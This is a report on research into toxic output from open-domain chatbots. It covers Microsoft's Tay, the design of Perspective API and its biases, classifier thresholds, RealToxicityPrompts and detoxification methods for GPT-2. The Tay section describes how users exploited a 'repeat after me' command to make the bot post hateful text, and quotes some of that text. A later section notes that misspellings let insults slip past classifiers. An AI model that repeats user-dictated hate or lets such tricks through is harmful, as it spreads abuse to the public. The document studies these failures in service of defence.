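# Keeping open-domain chatbots from producing toxic text: the research after Tay and why public failures continued

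## Tay's failure in 2016 and the ideas needed to follow the research

An open-domain chatbot is a program that converses on any subject, unlike one built for a single task such as booking tickets. Such programs get their language mostly from large amounts of human-written text, much of it online, and they can produce toxic replies, meaning rude, hateful, threatening or demeaning ones. Since 2016, researchers in companies and universities have developed ways to detect these replies, measure how often a system produces them, block them, and train systems that produce fewer. The best-known early failure was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took down in less than a day, after it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages.

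### What Tay was and what it posted

Microsoft's research division and its Bing search team built Tay for 18- to 24-year-olds and designed it to chat online like an American teenage girl. The company called it an experiment in "conversational understanding" and told users that Tay would get smarter the more they chatted with it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers first trained Tay on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, and it then ran for about 16 hours. It posted more than 96,000 tweets, or roughly a hundred a minute, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016).

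Business Insider's *Microsoft deletes racist, genocidal tweets from AI chatbot Tay* (2016) showed offensive tweets from Tay that denied the Holocaust, called for genocide and endorsed a white-supremacist slogan. Another called Zoe Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of online harassment, a "whore". Microsoft deleted the worst tweets within hours, but screenshots had already spread widely. The screenshots show what Tay posted, but they are poor evidence of how often it posted offensive tweets, since many of them came from the people who had set out to provoke it.

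Many of Tay's worst messages repeated text that users had told it to post. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the events from threads on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose regulars enjoy baiting strangers. The first thread about Tay opened at 11:00 on launch day. For nearly six hours, users tried to provoke the bot more or less at random, which amused them but, in the blogger's reading, did not corrupt it. At about 16:50, one user accidentally discovered an undocumented command: if a message said "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever came next. Within five minutes, someone had posted instructions on the board. Screenshots of the resulting messages can leave out the users' requests, so that only Tay's offensive reply is visible.

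Tay composed other messages without any such request. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When a reporter for MIT Technology Review teased it for failing to choose between two pop singers, it accused one of them of rape. The composed messages were also inconsistent. The Verge found that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cancer" and posted "i love feminism now", and had responded to the name of Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, with both praise and a transphobic jibe.

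### What nobody outside Microsoft knows

Public evidence is thin for the usual account that Tay learned racism from its users. IEEE Spectrum states that the bot absorbed some of the trolls' language and later used it unprompted, but its example is the Gervais sentence, and it identifies no user message from which Tay could have taken that. Exploring Possibility Space at first made the same claim, that Tay stored planted phrases and repeated them in later conversations, but withdrew it the same day after a search for cases found none. It interpreted the Gervais sentence as the ordinary output of a program that strings together associated words (Hitler, totalitarianism, atheism) from a large body of text.

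He acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code. He guessed that "repeat after me" was a rule left over from the developers, and he found the same command in ALICE, a much older rule-based chatbot, but nobody has confirmed the guess. An anonymous commenter on the blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay early on, described it as essentially a search engine that mostly retrieved replies rather than inventing them, which is also unconfirmed.

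Microsoft's statements do not settle what caused Tay's failure. The company told the press by email on 24 March that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", which attributes the problem to the bot's learning. A day later Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, published a fuller account, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), which attributed the failure to "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different repairs. If the vulnerability was a command like "repeat after me", removing the command would close it but would not stop a bot from picking up its users' opinions.

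### Microsoft's account and the comparison with XiaoIce

Lee wrote that the team had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot under various conditions. The team had prepared for many types of abuse, he wrote, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He took full responsibility but did not say what the oversight was.

Microsoft's filters for Tay most likely covered certain topics but did not effectively check what the repeat command made it post publicly. Business Insider's conclusion that Tay had no word filters at all is therefore probably too strong. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reported that Tay had begun answering questions about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in gaming, with one of a couple of nearly identical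 replies condemning it. Somebody had written those replies, either before launch or, as the Post suspected, while the trouble was going on. But the same article reported that Tay would repeat pretty much anything on command.

Microsoft had reason to be confident because its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce had been running since 2014 and, according to Lee, had 40 million users. Reporters at the time pointed to censorship to explain why XiaoIce had stayed presentable for two years when Tay lasted only a day. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, argued that XiaoIce had learned its language from a heavily policed web, where the authorities would soon shut down anyone trying to corrupt the bot, whereas Tay learned from Twitter, where people could say almost anything.

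That may be part of it, but XiaoIce's design offers a second explanation. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that found most of its replies by searching a database of earlier exchanges. The developers filtered that database, removing pairs with inappropriate content and keeping those that suited the bot's persona. When a user's message contained something improper, XiaoIce could give a reply that an editor had prepared. Microsoft did not add a component that composed new sentences until August 2017, well after Tay. XiaoIce also reused its own conversations, which supplied about 70 per cent of its replies by 2018. So reusing what users say need not ruin a chatbot if the material is screened first. The paper describes the system as it stood in 2018, and it is unclear how much of the screening was in place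 in early 2016 or whether Tay shared any of it.

### The early verdict: foreseeable

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, the computer ethicists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) treated Tay as an example of "learning software", meaning any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. The code of ordinary software is fixed at release, and someone on the team understands it well enough to trace an error to its source. Because this is no longer true of learning software, they argued, such software always has vulnerabilities like Tay's. In their view, the developers may not have foreseen this attack, but they should have expected the bot to do something they had not foreseen, and not knowing how a program will behave does not excuse whoever releases it. They had been publishing similar warnings since 2008.

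They asked four things of developers and lawmakers:

- a controlled environment for the first stage of learning, with volunteers who have agreed to take part and with some regulation of what they feed in;
- better law, including something like the review boards that vet university experiments on people;
- openness about what the developers do not know about their own system;
- more testing, more filtering and longer lead times than for other software.

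They also argued that people should have monitored Tay's output during its first day, and that this would have kept all the offensive posts from public view. At a hundred messages a minute and five seconds to read each one, only eight or nine people working without a break could have approved every tweet before it went out. Microsoft could have afforded that for a one-day experiment, but it was unworkable for a service with XiaoIce's 40 million users, so later research looked for ways to automate the reading.

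A weakness of the argument is that it assumes Tay changed through learning, which nobody outside Microsoft can verify. If the worst posts came from a fixed command, this was an ordinary software failure that routine quality checks should have caught, as Exploring Possibility Space maintained. The failure was foreseeable either way, but the remedies differ. Limiting the learning phase to volunteers helps if a bot's behavior drifts, while catching a forgotten command requires someone to review the feature list for ways trolls could abuse it.

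### How a chatbot produces a reply

Microsoft never published Tay's design. The chatbots that most later research deals with are built on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and estimates, for each word in its vocabulary, how likely that word is to come next. To answer a user, the system feeds in the conversation so far, picks one of the likelier next words, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It goes on like this until the word it picks is a marker that ends the reply. Zhou and colleagues write out the probability of a whole reply for XiaoIce's generator, and in simplified form it is a chain of such steps:

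P(reply | conversation) = P(word 1 | conversation) × P(word 2 | conversation, word 1) × P(word 3 | conversation, words 1 and 2) × …

No factor in this product represents truth or decency. The model produces a toxic reply when toxic words are likely, which depends on the training that set its probability estimates and the text it is continuing.

Training changes the model's estimates themselves, usually in two stages. In pre-training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust it until it predicts that text well. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) describes how chatbots have often been pre-trained on conversations from Twitter or the forum site Reddit, including the insults. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of text, such as dialogues that demonstrate a particular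 conversational skill.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the operator, such as "be polite and keep answers short", that the model receives before every conversation. It doesn't change the model's training, but it becomes part of the text from which the model predicts, which comes after the bar in the formula. An operator can rewrite it in a minute, and the change can make the model's replies better or worse.

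A classifier is a separate model that labels or scores a text, in this case for toxicity. Developers can run it on the user's message, the chatbot's draft reply, or both, and have the system send a harmless prepared answer when it flags something. The chatbot is still as likely to draft toxic text, but the user doesn't see the drafts that the classifier flags.

### Three ways of offending

If a user tells a chatbot that her new manager is a woman, and the bot answers that women cannot manage, the bot has started the offence itself. If it answers politely instead, the user may go on to say that women exaggerate their problems at work. A reply of "so true" contains no offensive word, but it endorses the remark. If the user then types "repeat after me" followed by a sentence saying that women belong at home, and the bot posts that sentence, it has repeated offensive text that the user supplied.

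The middle case resembles a real one. Dinan and colleagues cite a test in which Zo, the chatbot that Microsoft released some months after Tay, answered the same remark about women at work with "Heck women:(". They call this agreement with a user's offensive remark the "yea-sayer (ELIZA) effect", after a 1960s chatbot that reflected its users' words back to them, and they count parroting as a form of it. A system that generates harmful content of its own shows the "instigator (Tay) effect". That name fits the Gervais reply well enough, but many of Tay's worst posts were parroting, since users dictated them word for word.

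Parroting should be treated separately because it needs different remedies. Cleaner training data mainly helps with offensive remarks that the bot starts. Dinan and colleagues think that choices about data and modelling could cure those, and they cite an experiment in which a model trained on filtered conversations produced less offensive text but still responded badly to abuse. To avoid agreeing with a bigot, a system has to take account of the message it is replying to, because a classifier that checks only the reply will miss "so true". A classifier can find toxic words that the bot repeats, but cleaning the training data does little to stop the repetition, because the words come from the input. That input can include the operator's instructions, or posts and web pages that the system fetches while composing an answer, as well as the user's message.

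Tay failed in all three ways within a day, when developers had few published tools to prevent any of these failures, though they gained many over the following decade. This report covers which of these failures researchers learned to prevent and why chatbots kept failing in public, as xAI's Grok did in July 2025.

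## Deciding what counts as toxic and scoring it by machine

To detect a chatbot's toxic messages automatically, developers need a classifier. They define what counts as toxic, have people label examples, train the classifier on the labels, adjust its scores so they can be interpreted, and choose the score above which a text counts as toxic. For most of the decade after Tay, many researchers avoided this work by using Perspective API, a free online classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit opened in 2017. Perspective takes a text and returns a score between 0 and 1.

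### Writing the definition

Perspective grew out of a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women whom the Gamergate campaign had targeted, according to Rieder and Skop's *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021). The staff concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations and built that idea into their definition. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Perspective also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity, sexually explicit text and attacks on identity.

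The definition suits a newspaper that wants its readers to keep commenting, but its assumption that toxic comments drive people away is doubtful. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people spent less time on social media when toxic posts were removed from their feeds, so some readers evidently stay for those posts. The definition also fits chatbots poorly, because a bot that answers a sexist remark with "so true" is not being rude, and the user may well keep talking.

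Perspective's published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the people labelling its training examples were told either one was enough. Perspective therefore learned a broader category than the published definition describes.

### Having people label examples

The data behind Perspective began with Wikipedia, where editors argue on "talk pages" attached to articles and user profiles. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) asked paid online workers whether comments from these pages contained a personal attack or harassment. The researchers tested several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. Workers first had to pass a ten-question test, and at least ten of them judged each comment.

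In a random sample of 37,611 Wikipedia comments, a majority of raters saw a personal attack in only 0.9 per cent. A classifier learns little from so few examples, so the researchers added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time they were blocked for personal attacks. Attacks made up 16.9 per cent of the added comments and 11.7 per cent of the combined set. A companion set listed in Jigsaw's *Research* covers toxicity rather than personal attacks. About 5,000 workers rated some 160,000 Wikipedia comments for it, and Jigsaw released the data in a public competition.

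The raters often disagreed. Wulczyn and colleagues measured agreement at 0.45, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and they describe this as typical for such work. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 85 per cent of comments drew some disagreement, and even people who agreed that a comment was toxic could differ over whether it was a threat or an insult. A classifier trained on such labels reproduces the average opinion of its raters. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledged that they knew little about their 4,053 raters, whose idea of an attack might differ from that of Wikipedia's editors.

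### Training the classifier

Wulczyn and colleagues used simple classifiers that split a comment into short pieces and learn how strongly each piece is associated with the label "attack". Strings of one to five characters worked better as pieces than whole words did, and they suspected that misspellings were the reason. A word-based classifier treats "idi0t" and "idiot" as unrelated words, but the two share the character strings "id" and "idi".

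The researchers also compared two ways of using the ten judgments. If seven of ten raters see an attack, a developer can record the majority's answer, 1, or the share, 0.7. Training on shares produced better classifiers, even for predicting the majority's answer. Given a random attack and a random harmless comment, the best classifier ranked the attack higher about 97 per cent of the time. When the researchers tested a classifier against the judgments of ten new raters, it did slightly better than the pooled judgments of three people.

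Perspective started as a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, The New York Times and other news sites. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which used Perspective to test language models, reported that it had a ranking accuracy of 97 per cent. A later version, trained on 38 million records, covered 18 languages.

### What a score of 0.5 means

If a classifier is trained on the share of raters who called each text an attack, a score of 0.5 predicts that half of raters would call the text an attack. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, explains its scores similarly: "You are an idiot" might score 0.8 because eight out of ten people would see it as toxic. On this reading, the score does not measure severity. A mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss.

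Gehman and colleagues read Jigsaw's score as the probability that a text is toxic. They had some basis for this because Jigsaw calibrates its scores, rescaling the raw output so that, for example, about 70 per cent of texts scoring 0.7 are toxic. But calibration holds only for a mix of texts like the one used to calibrate. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw used a set that was half toxic and half harmless, and almost no real traffic has that mix.

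Bayes' rule gives the correction. If *s* is a score calibrated on an even mix and *p* is the share of toxic texts in the real traffic, then

P(toxic | score *s*) = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*))

When *p* is 0.5, the formula returns *s*. When one text in a hundred is toxic, a text that scores 0.5 has a 1 per cent probability of being toxic, the same as a text picked at random. A score of 0.9 corresponds to about 8 per cent, and a score of 0.99 to 50 per cent. The calculation assumes that the toxic and harmless texts in the traffic resemble Jigsaw's toxic and harmless examples. That is never quite true, but the gap between score and probability is too large for a raw score to be read as a probability.

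### Choosing the threshold

To act on a classifier's scores, a developer needs a threshold above which a message is flagged as toxic. In an invented example, a chatbot writes 100,000 messages, about as many as Tay posted, and 1 per cent of them are toxic. The classifier catches 90 per cent of the toxic messages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 900 of the 1,000 toxic messages and 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so only about 15 per cent of its 5,850 flags are right. The other flags are false positives, harmless messages marked as toxic.

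Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. The figures in this table are also invented:

| Threshold | Toxic messages caught (of 1,000) | Harmless messages flagged (of 99,000) | Share of flags that are right | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 970 | 11,880 | 8% | 0.14 |
| As in the example | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 0.26 |
| Higher | 700 | 990 | 41% | 0.52 |
| Much higher | 500 | 198 | 72% | 0.59 |

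The F1 score in the last column combines the share of flags that are right (*P*) with the share of toxic texts caught (*R*), as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Researchers like it because it puts a classifier's performance in one number. Here it is highest in the bottom row, but few developers who remember Tay would choose that row, because half of the toxic messages get through.

The share of toxic text in the test data matters just as much. On data like the combined Wikipedia set, where 11.7 per cent of comments are attacks, about 70 per cent of the same classifier's flags would be correct. A developer who reads that figure in a paper and uses the classifier on ordinary traffic, where toxic comments are rarer, will get far more false alarms than the paper suggests.

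Wulczyn and colleagues set their threshold at 0.425, where the classifier produced as many misses as false alarms. It caught 63 per cent of attacks, and 63 per cent of the comments it flagged were attacks. It flagged only 0.34 per cent of harmless comments. This threshold suits researchers estimating how common attacks are, because the two kinds of error cancel out, but a filter using it would let through more than a third of attacks.

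The right threshold depends on what happens to a flagged text. Rieder and Skop describe websites that use Perspective to warn commenters before they post, to sort comments for human moderators, or to publish low-scoring comments without review. A needless warning delays a commenter by a few seconds. A chatbot that replaces a harmless reply with a prepared one annoys its user, and one that does so often becomes useless. But a single toxic reply that gets through can end up as a screenshot in the news. Coral, a comment tool for news sites, sets its default threshold at 0.8, while Gehman and colleagues used 0.5. Hartmann and colleagues complain that the choice of threshold in research papers was often arbitrary and unreported.

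### Harmless text that scores as toxic

False positives are a more serious problem when they affect some groups more than others. Fortune (2017) reported that Jigsaw's model scored phrases like "I am a gay black woman" as toxic, while "I am a man" scored very low. This happened even though, according to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the team had audited the raters' labels and the model had done well on its test data.

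A classifier can mistake harmless comments for toxic ones because of the mix of examples in its training data. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments in their Wikipedia data but in only 0.5 per cent of comments overall. People had mostly labelled the comments correctly, but the word appeared in abuse so often that the classifier treated the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

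To measure the effect, these researchers, who worked at Jigsaw, put identity terms into harmless sentence templates ("I am a … person, ask me anything") and hateful ones ("I hate all …"), producing 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the 127,820 training comments. These passages contained the terms most over-represented in abuse. For each term, they matched the balance of toxic and harmless examples to that of the whole dataset, separately for short and long comments. As a control, they trained another version with the same number of random passages.

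For each identity term, the researchers compared the false positive rate with the overall rate and added up the differences. The targeted passages cut this total by 29 per cent, while the random ones raised it slightly. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed. However, most of the unevenness remained, and the method requires someone to list the affected words in advance.

Perspective's scores also still varied with the identity a sentence mentioned. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reported a score of 0.32 for "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment", against 0.03 for the same sentence with "French man". A filter set at 0.5 would allow both. But a tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, cites a Perspective score of 0.51 for "I am a lesbian" and 0.2 for "I am a man", so the same filter would block the first sentence and allow the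 second.

Dialect causes a similar problem, even without any identity term. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) compare harmless phrases in African American English with their equivalents in general American English. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95 per cent and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6 per cent. They also trained a classifier on a widely used set of about 25,000 tweets that raters had marked as hate speech, offensive or neither. Among tweets that raters had not called offensive, it wrongly labelled 46 per cent of those in African American English as offensive, against 9 per cent of those in English associated with white users. With a larger set of about 100,000 tweets, the rates for the similar label "abusive" were 26 and 4.5 per cent.

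These figures depend on another program's estimate of each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. They may also understate the problem, since they include only tweets that the raters had judged inoffensive, and the raters' own judgments contributed to it. Sap and colleagues showed this in an experiment with 1,351 tweets. When workers saw only the text, they said that 42.5 per cent of the tweets in African American English could offend somebody. The figure fell to 33 per cent when the instructions pointed out the dialect, and to 30 per cent when they pointed to the author's likely race. About three quarters of the workers described themselves as white.

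Perspective's bias against African American English varied with the material. The correlation between its toxicity scores and the likelihood that a tweet was in African American English was 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled datasets, but only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets. The labelled datasets contain far more abuse and swearing than everyday Twitter did, and those are the texts that are hard for a filter to classify.

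### Toxic text that scores as harmless

Users can get an insult past a classifier by misspelling it. Training on strings of characters helps if the altered word keeps enough of its original letters, but it doesn't help with coded hate, which uses ordinary words that are insulting only to readers who know the code. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective regularly missed hate that depends on background knowledge, and they cite a study in which it detected antisemitism only at a very basic level. In another study, on tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 score against human judgments of incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold. The low score is partly due to the researchers' choice of task, since Jigsaw didn't build the tool to detect political incivility.

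Perspective also scored each text on its own, so it would miss a reply of "so true" that endorses a bigoted remark. A study in Jigsaw's list of research found that seeing the previous comment changed raters' verdicts on some comments, but giving classifiers the same context did not seem to improve their performance. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its public documentation did not mention, so an insult at the end of a long reply would not affect the score.

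Outside English, toxicity scores could be too low or too high. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

All of this concerns text written by people, but a chatbot developer needs to score text written by a machine. Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgment on 100 web documents and 100 passages by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They agreed with it on 88 per cent of the web documents but only 80 per cent of the GPT-2 passages. With samples this small, the eight-point gap could be chance. The correlation between their ratings and Perspective's scores also fell, from 0.83 to 0.65, which is harder to attribute to chance. A classifier trained on newspaper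 comments is probably somewhat less reliable on a chatbot's replies.

### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective, partly because slurs and coded language change, but it did not number the versions or announce every update. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used Perspective to rescore the roughly 100,000 sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored before September 2020. They reported the results in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). Although the text was identical, the number of openings counted as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way.

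This damaged comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, ranked 37 models by how much toxic text they produced, using scores collected when each model joined. About six months after HELM launched, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same stored output. On the main measure, 13 models got new results and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place.

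New methods for reducing toxicity could look better than they are in the same way. Researchers often score their own method with the current version of Perspective but copy rival methods' scores from older papers. This favours the new method if the current version gives lower scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of UDDIA, a method published only months earlier, its average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent. Some rivals' scores fell by more, so UDDIA compared less well with them than its paper had reported.

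Pozzobon and colleagues did not test whether the later versions of Perspective were more accurate, though they may well have been. But scores from 2020 and 2023 did not measure the same thing. They recommend that researchers publish their models' output, record the date of scoring, and rescore everything before comparing. Researchers cannot rescore the output of models whose companies keep it private.

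### One tool at every stage

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers to see how much researchers relied on Perspective. Eighteen criticized the tool, 83 tested it against other classifiers or labels, and 50 used it to study online discussion. Another 29 used it to filter training data for language models, and 61 used it to grade their output. Companies did the same. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as users.

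Using one classifier for several of these jobs hides its mistakes. Suppose a developer deletes every training text that Perspective scores above 0.5, trains a model on the rest and then uses Perspective to grade the model's output. Harmless African American English that scores above 0.5 is deleted, so the model writes less of it and its grade improves. Veiled antisemitism that scores low stays in the training data, and the model can repeat it without hurting its grade. Some researchers also trained new classifiers on Perspective's scores and then judged them by how well they matched Perspective.

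Vasserman acknowledged part of this danger, telling Tech Brew that removing too much text can leave a model unable to talk about certain identities. She said Jigsaw had added harmless examples and tested for the bias. Hartmann and colleagues concede that their evidence for a self-reinforcing loop is qualitative and that they have not measured the loop's size. They also warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its competitors. Its faults are well known largely because Jigsaw published its data and its own tests, which few companies do.

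### The closure and the replacements

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool, and offers no direct help with switching to another. Jigsaw reports in *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* that more than 1,000 partners had used the service, almost two billion times a day. Pozzobon and colleagues had proposed rescoring old results as a remedy, but nobody will be able to do so after the closure. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these as a baseline for comparing other classifiers, but not to score new texts.

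The available replacements solve some of these problems and keep others:

- **Detoxify** is a free classifier that developers can download and keep. Its makers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and it covers seven languages. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone.
- **OpenAI's moderation service** is free and sorts text into thirteen fixed categories. Like Perspective, it runs on the company's computers, and the model behind its "latest" label can change.
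- **Llama Guard and ShieldGemma** are language models that read a written policy along with the text and judge whether the text violates it. Developers can download a fixed copy and write their own definition. Results are then comparable only between people who use the same policy, and few keep careful records of the wording.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a clear definition of what it measures and results that others can reproduce. They compared the tools without running them, so they did not test accuracy.

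Many users are switching to general-purpose language models instead. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online forums, people who relied on Perspective are advised to do this. When one user objected that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 was not good enough, they were told that the model was several versions out of date. A newer model may well do better, but switching models also changes how toxicity is scored, as happened each time Jigsaw retrained Perspective. To measure the effect on a chatbot's filter, a developer needs a fixed set of examples labelled by people, preferably conversations with chatbots rather than comments on news articles.

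## Measuring and reducing toxic text in the underlying language model

A developer with a toxicity classifier can test a language model before building a chatbot on it. The usual test is RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. The model continues each opening many times, and Perspective scores the continuations. The researchers also used the test to compare ways of making GPT-2 less toxic.

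### How RealToxicityPrompts works

The prompts come from sentences in the OpenWebText Corpus, about eight million English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Only about 2 per cent of these pages scored 0.5 or more on Perspective, so a random sample would have contained few toxic sentences. Gehman and colleagues therefore scored individual sentences and drew 25,000 from each of four bands: below 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and above 0.75. They cut each sentence in half, kept the first half as the prompt and scored the two halves separately. This left 21,744 toxic prompts, which scored at least 0.5, and 77,272 non-toxic ones. The prompts average about 12 tokens (words or pieces of words).

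"Harmless" describes only the opening of each sentence. Half of the original sentences were toxic, but only 22 per cent of the openings were, so more than a third of the harmless openings must be first halves of toxic sentences. Some of them stop where an insult is a likely continuation, for instance after "full of" or just after an opening quotation mark. A model will therefore probably produce toxic text more often on this test than when it continues ordinary writing.

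The model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. At every step it draws at random from the smallest set of likely tokens that together hold 90 per cent of the probability, so the continuations differ. If *s*(*i*, *j*) is the toxicity score of continuation *j* of prompt *i*, and there are *N* prompts, the two metrics are:

Expected maximum toxicity = (1/*N*) × the sum over all prompts *i* of the highest *s*(*i*, *j*)

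Toxicity probability = (number of prompts whose highest *s*(*i*, *j*) is at least 0.5) / *N*

Suppose there are only two prompts, and the most toxic continuation scores 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other. The expected maximum toxicity is then 0.6 and the toxicity probability is 50 per cent. Both metrics depend on the most toxic of the 25 continuations for each prompt, so they go up if the model generates more, and results based on different numbers of continuations are not comparable.

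### What the early models scored

GPT-2 produced toxic text at least once in 25 tries for 48 per cent of the harmless prompts and 88 per cent of the toxic ones. Its expected maximum toxicity, the average of the highest score in each set of 25 tries, was 0.51 for harmless prompts and 0.75 for toxic ones. GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger than the version of GPT-2 tested, had similar rates of 50 and 87 per cent. CTRL, which can imitate a chosen kind of source, still produced toxic text for 44 per cent of harmless prompts when set to write in the style of Wikipedia.

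The models produced toxic text even without a prompt. The expected highest toxicity score passed 0.5 within 100 unprompted generations for all five models, and passed 0.9 within 1,000 for most of them.

Gehman and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data and estimated that 4.3 per cent of the documents in GPT-2's training set were toxic, although OpenAI had excluded some offensive Reddit forums when collecting it. At least 40,000 of the documents had been shared on The_Donald, a forum that Reddit later restricted, and 4,000 on WhiteRights, which it banned. The researchers also trained GPT-2 further on toxic documents, and its toxicity probability on harmless prompts rose from 48 to 77 per cent. This experiment is better evidence than the forum counts that training data causes toxic output, because the researchers changed the data and measured the effect.

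### From 25 tries to one reply

A toxicity probability of 48 per cent does not mean that half of GPT-2's continuations were toxic. If every harmless prompt had the same chance *p* of producing toxic text on each try, then

1 − (1 − *p*)^25 = 0.48, so *p* = 1 − 0.52^(1/25) ≈ 0.026

or about 2.6 per cent per try. The same calculation for toxic prompts gives about 8 per cent.

The prompts are not all alike, so the true average must be higher than this. The toxicity probability counts a prompt once whether it produces toxic text on one of its 25 tries or on 20. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) gave GPT-2 one try per prompt and found toxic text in 4.2 per cent of cases. Their figure fits the argument but is only a rough check, because they used an unspecified part of the collection and Perspective had changed in the meantime.

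A public chatbot writes so much that even a toxicity rate of a few per cent produces many toxic replies. At 2.6 per cent, Tay's 96,000 tweets would have included about 2,500 toxic ones. At one in 10,000, there would have been about ten, but a service that answers a million messages a day would still produce a hundred toxic replies daily. Hostile users increase the risk by trying repeatedly. If a chatbot fails once in 1,000 attempts, somebody who makes 700 attempts has an even chance of getting a toxic reply to screenshot. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google language model, says that in products that suggest text, even one toxic suggestion in 100 "is likely to be very problematic".

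### Five ways of making GPT-2 less toxic

Gehman and colleagues compared remedies that retrain the model with others that change only how it picks words.

The simplest form of retraining is to continue GPT-2's training on clean text. The researchers scored the web corpus with Perspective, kept the least toxic 2 per cent, about 150,000 documents, and trained the model on them for three more rounds. The toxicity probability fell from 48 to 23 per cent on harmless prompts and from 88 to 59 per cent on toxic ones, so the retrained model could still continue an insult. It predicted ordinary web text almost as well as before.

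Control tokens also require retraining, but on a mixture of toxic and non-toxic documents. Each document starts with a marker giving its label, from which the model is supposed to learn what each kind of text looks like. When using the model, the developer puts the non-toxic marker in front of the prompt. This hardly helped, as the toxicity probability was still 44 per cent.

Banning words takes less computation. The system sets a token's probability to zero whenever that token would complete a word on a list of slurs and swearwords. With this filter, GPT-2 still produced toxic text for 43 per cent of the harmless prompts, since a sentence can threaten or demean somebody in ordinary words. The figure was 39 per cent with a milder variant, which learned how strongly each token is associated with toxic text and raised the probability of tokens with weaker associations.

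The most elaborate method was PPLM ("plug and play language model"), which attaches a small toxicity classifier to the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its next prediction. Before the model picks each token, PPLM calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which to change those numbers to lower the classifier's toxicity score. It shifts them slightly in that direction and repeats this several times. PPLM had the lowest toxicity probability of all the methods, 17 per cent, but it took 14 seconds instead of 0.2 to generate a continuation of only 20 tokens.

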